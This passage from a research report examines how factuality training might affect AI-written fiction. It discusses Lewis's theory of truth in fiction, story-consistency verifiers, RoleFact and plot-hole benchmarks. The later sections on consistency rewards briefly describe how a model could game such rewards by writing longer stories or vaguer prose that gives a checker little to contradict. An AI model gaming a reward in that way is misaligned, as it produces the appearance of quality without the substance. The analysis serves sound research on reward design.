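The training prompts are factual, so training never directly rewards adding a disclaimer to a story. Abilities unrelated to the prompts also seem to survive this kind of training. After Binary RAR training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 92.8 to 93.4 on the GSM8K mathematics test and from 83.5 to 86.1 on the HumanEval programming test. Tong Chen and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code did not suffer because the training data had little overlap with them. The same may be true of stories, but they have more in common with long factual answers than code does, since stories and factual answers are both open-ended prose.

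The KL penalty also limits how much the model changes, but it is calculated only on responses to the training prompts. If those prompts include no stories, a large change in the model's stories does not itself increase the penalty. The penalty can limit such a change only indirectly, by restraining the weight changes that factual prompts produce.

Developers could provide this protection directly by including story prompts and giving every story the same reward. Under GRPO, only the KL penalty would then affect the stories, pulling them back toward the original model's stories, including any faults in them.

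Models can usually distinguish a request for a story from a factual question. Most of the stories in Khatun and Brown's study used the stipulated statement in some form, even though the models were old and some were small. The role-play experiments described earlier also suggest that a model can speak as a character without treating the character's false beliefs as true.

This protection depends on the request being clearly labeled as fiction, as in "a story in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo." Someone might instead write, "It is 1816, and the Emperor has just returned from London. What does he do about the Bank of England?" A model could treat this as a game or as a factual question based on a mistake, and a learned habit of correcting mistakes would make the second reading more likely. If factuality training does affect fiction, the effect should appear in unlabeled requests before it appears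 in plain requests for a story.

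## Can a verifier check a story against the story's own facts?

A model that accepts a fictional premise still has to stick to it. A gate that exempts stories from checking misses errors such as making Osgood Pell right-handed when the user asked for a left-handed character. A verifier could catch these errors by comparing each part of the story with the request and with earlier parts. It would need a rule for what counts as true in a story, including the many things the text never mentions.

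### What makes a sentence true in a story

People who say "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" are getting something right, even though the sentence isn't true of the real London. *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) explains this with an operator, "in such-and-such fiction", which speakers usually leave out. With the operator restored, the sentence describes what the stories contain. Conan Doyle, however, was only pretending to assert things when he wrote them.

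Lewis defines the operator using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In the simplest version, a sentence is true in a story if it holds in every possible world where somebody tells that story as known fact. This version counts too few sentences as true. The text never mentions how many nostrils Holmes has, so he has only one in some of those worlds, and "Holmes has two nostrils" doesn't count as true in the story. García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* uses this example, along with the fact that Holmes would need longer to walk from Baker Street to Waterloo Station than to Paddington.

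Lewis therefore counts only the worlds that differ least from a chosen standard, and he offers two standards:

- **The real world:** London's streets are where the map puts them, unless the story moves them.
- **The beliefs of the community the story came from:** in a tale by people who thought the Sun circled the Earth, it does.

The first standard arguably makes it true in the Holmes stories that Donald Trump won the 2016 election. García-Carpintero reports that one philosopher finds this absurd and another readily accepts it.

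The choice between the two standards determines what a verifier searches. Suppose a story set in 1895 puts a character on a Sunday train that, according to an old timetable, didn't run. This is an error by the first standard but not by the second, because hardly any reader has a belief about that timetable.

A common objection to the original analysis concerns stories that contradict themselves. Watson has one war wound, which is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and in his leg in another. No possible world fits both, so the analysis makes every sentence true in the Holmes stories, which would be useless to a verifier looking for contradictions.

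Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, replies that we can divide an inconsistent story into consistent fragments and count a sentence as true if it is true in at least one of them. It is then true that the wound is in the shoulder and true that it is in the leg, but not true that it is in both. A verifier that followed this rule would accept a later mention of either place and reject a wound in the hand.

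### Which real facts survive in an alternate history?

In the story where Napoleon wins at Waterloo, the real-world standard keeps as many real facts as the changed battle allows. Applying it gives roughly this result:

- What happened before the battle stays. Napoleon escaped from Elba that February, and the Congress of Vienna signed its Final Act nine days before Waterloo.
- What doesn't depend on the battle also stays. The summer of 1816 is still cold, because the volcano Tambora erupted in April 1815.
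- What followed from the defeat goes, including Napoleon's exile on Saint Helena.

The year of Napoleon's death is harder to check. He died in 1821, probably of stomach cancer, and he might have died that year even if he had been in Paris. A verifier can't settle this with search results, so it should accept the year the writer chooses.

Many other questions are open in the same way. In *Unreal Patterns*, Beverley, Logan and Smith (2025) also hold that claims about fiction need a context, and they point out that there is no answer to what color eyes Superman's grandmother's grandfather had. A model that continues the story may pick a color, so a verifier has to pass claims that the story neither supports nor contradicts.

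### A procedure, and three claims to try it on

These ideas suggest a procedure:

1. List the premises in the user's request and the facts in the text so far, noting which character or narrator states each one.
2. Compare each new claim with the list. Fail it if it contradicts something there, unless the story accounts for the change.
3. If the claim is about a real person, place or event, decide whether the story leaves the relevant fact unchanged. If it does, search for outside evidence and fail the claim if the evidence contradicts it.
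4. Pass every other claim and add it to the list.

Step 2 includes this exception because stories consist largely of changes. *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a benchmark for storytelling in simulated worlds, has a similar rule. A new passage is inconsistent only if it conflicts with an established fact and no stated or clearly implied event reconciles the two. A man who is in Glasgow in one chapter can be in Leith in the next if he could have taken a train.

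Both comparisons use the contradiction rule. A support rule would fail almost every new event even with the story as evidence, because the first chapter seldom proves what happens in the second. This also limits what developers can borrow from rewards for faithfulness to a supplied document, such as HARPO's, since a story has to add to its source in a way that a summary shouldn't.

Suppose a user asks for a realistic story about Wilmot Dace, a retired lighthouse keeper living in Glasgow in 1911. The first page mentions that his sister Ada died in 1902. The table shows how the rules apply to three claims from the next page, assuming a web search finds nobody called Wilmot or Ada Dace.

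| Claim | Web search, support rule | Web search, contradiction rule | The procedure above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dace rents a room above a sailmaker's shop | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Ada meets him at the station in 1911 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The River Forth runs through Glasgow | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The claim about the room is consistent with everything so far, so the verifier passes it and adds it to the list. Ada's appearance contradicts the story's own facts, which no search engine could reveal. The third claim is a real-world error, because Glasgow's river is the Clyde and the request doesn't change that. If the user had asked for a fantasy Glasgow with rearranged rivers, this claim would pass too.

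Step 3 is the hardest to automate because it requires judging the genre and what the changed facts would have affected. A verifier that searched too readily would go back to correcting the premise.

### Checking characters against their scripts

*Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces RoleFact, a system that checks what a model says while playing an established character. The model drafts an answer using a description of the character and relevant scenes from the script. It then splits the draft into atomic claims and compares each one with the scenes.

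If the scenes support a claim, it stays. For any other claim, the program asks the model m times whether the storyline supports it. If the model says yes k times, the claim stays when

k/m ≥ t,

where t is the confidence threshold. Sadeq and colleagues set t to 0.6, so a claim with six yeses out of ten would survive. Finally, the model rewrites its answer without the claims that failed.

The second check is useful because the retrieved scenes cover only part of a script, while a model may remember much more about a famous film. Raising the threshold makes characters reveal fewer things they shouldn't know yet, but it also removes detail from the answers. Sadeq and colleagues used a separate set of interviews to choose 0.6 as a compromise, which also gave the best precision on two of their four tasks.

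RoleFact was tested on interviews with characters from films and plays. The adversarial questions mix up different stories, such as asking Anakin Skywalker from *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*. Without RoleFact, the model playing Anakin called Spock a wise mentor, but with RoleFact it denied any connection to him. For GPT-3.5, the share of claims supported by the script rose from 0.61 to 0.72 on these questions, a relative gain of 18%.

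Other questions placed a character at a particular moment in the plot. In one, Harry Potter has just arrived at Hogwarts, and the ordinary model had him talk about things he learns years later. Sadeq and colleagues call this temporal hallucination. In interviews about specific scenes, RoleFact reduced such claims by 44%, from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 answers. When characters had to reply to lines from the script, it reduced them by 33%.

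The answers stayed almost as informative, with 3.7 supported claims each on the adversarial questions, down from 3.8. A stricter version that kept only what the retrieved scenes supported left 2.8 supported claims per answer and had a lower precision of 0.65. The model's memory therefore helped with both precision and the number of supported claims.

That is a problem for new stories, because no model has memorized anything about Wilmot Dace. When Sadeq and colleagues anonymized the prompts to reduce the model's reliance on memory, RoleFact's precision fell from 0.72 to 0.56. The system also follows a support rule, which suits an interview about an existing plot but would delete most new events. It edits answers without training the model, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a reward.

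One adversarial question asks Gobber, the blacksmith in *How to Train Your Dragon*, to describe his wedding to Queen Elsa of Arendelle. The ordinary model invented a ceremony with dragons overhead, while RoleFact's Gobber said he knew of no such wedding. Sadeq and colleagues count the ceremony as a hallucination, but a user who wanted a crossover story would have preferred it. RoleFact has no way to add that user's premise to the script.

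### Finding plot holes

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, use Lewis's theory to define a continuity error. Let F be the set of statements in a story, and B(F) the background beliefs that readers can carry over into it. A statement e is a continuity error if

F without e, together with B(F without e), implies not-e.

If the rest of the story and the readers' ordinary knowledge rule out e, then e is a mistake. This test is close to steps 2 and 3 combined, but a verifier checking an unfinished story can only use the part of the story that comes before the claim.

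To create test cases, Ahuja and colleagues took a fact from the opening of a published short story and had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original opening to the rest of the rewritten story, and people confirmed that the result contradicted itself. The benchmark has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, averaging about 730 words.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 76% of the stories correctly. Guessing would give 50%. Undergraduate English majors did equally well as the model on a sample of 50. On a second set of stories averaging 2,700 words, the best result was 61%, from OpenAI's o1, and most models did little better than guessing. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do much better.

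Models wrongly flagged characters who were bluffing or only pretending to be nice, and they treated magic in fairy tales as a logical error. A simpler program that compared sentences two at a time reported a contradiction in nearly every story, including those that had none. Two sentences can seem to conflict until the reader knows what happened between them, so a verifier that checks atomic claims without their context could make the same mistake.

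In longer stories, contradictory passages can be far apart. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026; not the group behind KLCF) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to find contradictions and quote both passages. On average, a geographical contradiction came 31% of the story's length after the fact it contradicted. That is about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story, while VeriScore's extractor reads only a few sentences at a time.

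To test this checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 17%, so people also miss many errors in long fiction. The checker's categories include clashes with the real setting, such as a lady in Victorian London texting on an iPhone.

They also measured how uncertain two Qwen models were about each next word. The larger model's uncertainty was 12% higher in contradictory passages than in the text as a whole, and the smaller model's was 19% higher. A confidence scorer might therefore help locate contradictions. But unusual inventions are also hard to predict, so a scorer that used confidence alone would probably flag some of the most original sentences too.

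Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, give the writing model a record much like the list in step 1. It contains each character's current situation, past events, and setups the plot has not yet resolved, such as a planted clue. The model updates the record after every chapter. In stories of about 10,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 6.4 reported contradictions per 10,000 words with the record and 9.2 with a running summary. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better with the summary, at 6.7 compared with 6.8, so the benefit at this length depends on the model.

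Wan and Chen also found that a judge undercounts errors in long stories. When a judge read whole stories, the errors it reported per word fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000, because it couldn't list every contradiction. They therefore ask for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, with everything earlier available as evidence. A training reward for long stories would need a similar limit, or a model could increase its reward simply by writing more.

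Totals from different studies aren't comparable either. The writing system DOME scored 1.0 errors per 10,000 words in Li and colleagues' tests and between 6.9 and 9.6 in Wan and Chen's. The two studies used different judging instructions and probably different underlying models.

### Consistency as a training reward

Some researchers have begun to include consistency in rewards for stories. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model that picks the better of two stories and explains the choice, considering character consistency along with originality and emotional engagement.

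*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to retelling a short story after one fact has changed. In one example, Max and May play darts in a tavern and May wins. The changed premise is that they didn't play, because they weren't competitive. May still won in the retelling by a version of the Olmo model trained to imitate examples. The retellings by both versions trained with reinforcement learning fit the premise, and in one of them the pair sang a song instead. But the original Olmo model's retelling fit it too, so this example doesn't show that the reward helped.

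Context-faithful training teaches models to answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicts common knowledge. This could help with the same problem, because a model that accepts a passage about a marshmallow Moon might also keep to a changed premise in a story. But the training tasks described in the previous section had a correct answer in the passage, which a story doesn't have.

The plot-hole results suggest how much false alarms could distort training. The published accuracy and recall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that it wrongly flagged about 31% of the stories without plot holes. Suppose a developer used its verdicts as a pass-or-fail reward in GRPO, with groups of four error-free stories. If the false alarms were independent, about 76% of the groups would receive mixed scores, and training would favor some stories over others even though none contained an error. Bluffing characters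 and magic triggered some of the false alarms, so the model might learn to use both less often, though this is conjecture.

A model could also avoid contradictions by stating less. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were about 9,050 words long and GPT-4o's about 1,240. Dividing the number of errors by story length corrects for the difference in length, but not for vague writing, which gives later chapters little to contradict.

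Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make a story better. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the record kept by Wan and Chen's system cut reported contradictions by 30% compared with the running summary, but the writing score only rose from 8.95 to 9.00. Readers have also forgiven Conan Doyle for putting Watson's wound in his shoulder in one story and his leg in another. A developer who used a consistency reward would still need a separate measure of quality.

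### Twists, lying narrators and impossible plots

Writers sometimes contradict an earlier page on purpose. If Ada faked her death in 1902, her appearance at the station is a good twist, but step 2 fails it unless the story has already explained it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't distinguish surprise endings or deliberately delayed information from mistakes. Waiting for the finished story would help only with twists that the author eventually explains, which some authors never do.

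Narrators may also lie. Lewis discusses a song in which an old stockman called Ugly Dave boasts about his riding, his shearing and much else, until he claims to be "duke of every blasted thing". In the song, Dave is lying. This is why step 1 records who states each fact. If a writer added a verse in which Dave falls off his horse, a verifier that had stored "Dave is the best rider" as a fact, rather than as Dave's claim, would wrongly fail the verse. Knowing when to distrust the speaker is harder. Lewis admits that he can't explain how a singer who pretends to be Dave lying differs from one who pretends to be Dave telling the truth.

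Other stories depend on a contradiction. García-Carpintero describes Julio Cortázar's "The Continuity of Parks", in which a man reads a novel whose events turn out to be happening around him and lead to his murder. He uses the example to argue against Lewis's assumption that readers always imagine somebody telling the story as known fact. A verifier following the procedure above could easily reject the ending, because characters in a novel can't kill its reader, and a reward based on that verdict would favor a version in which the man survives.
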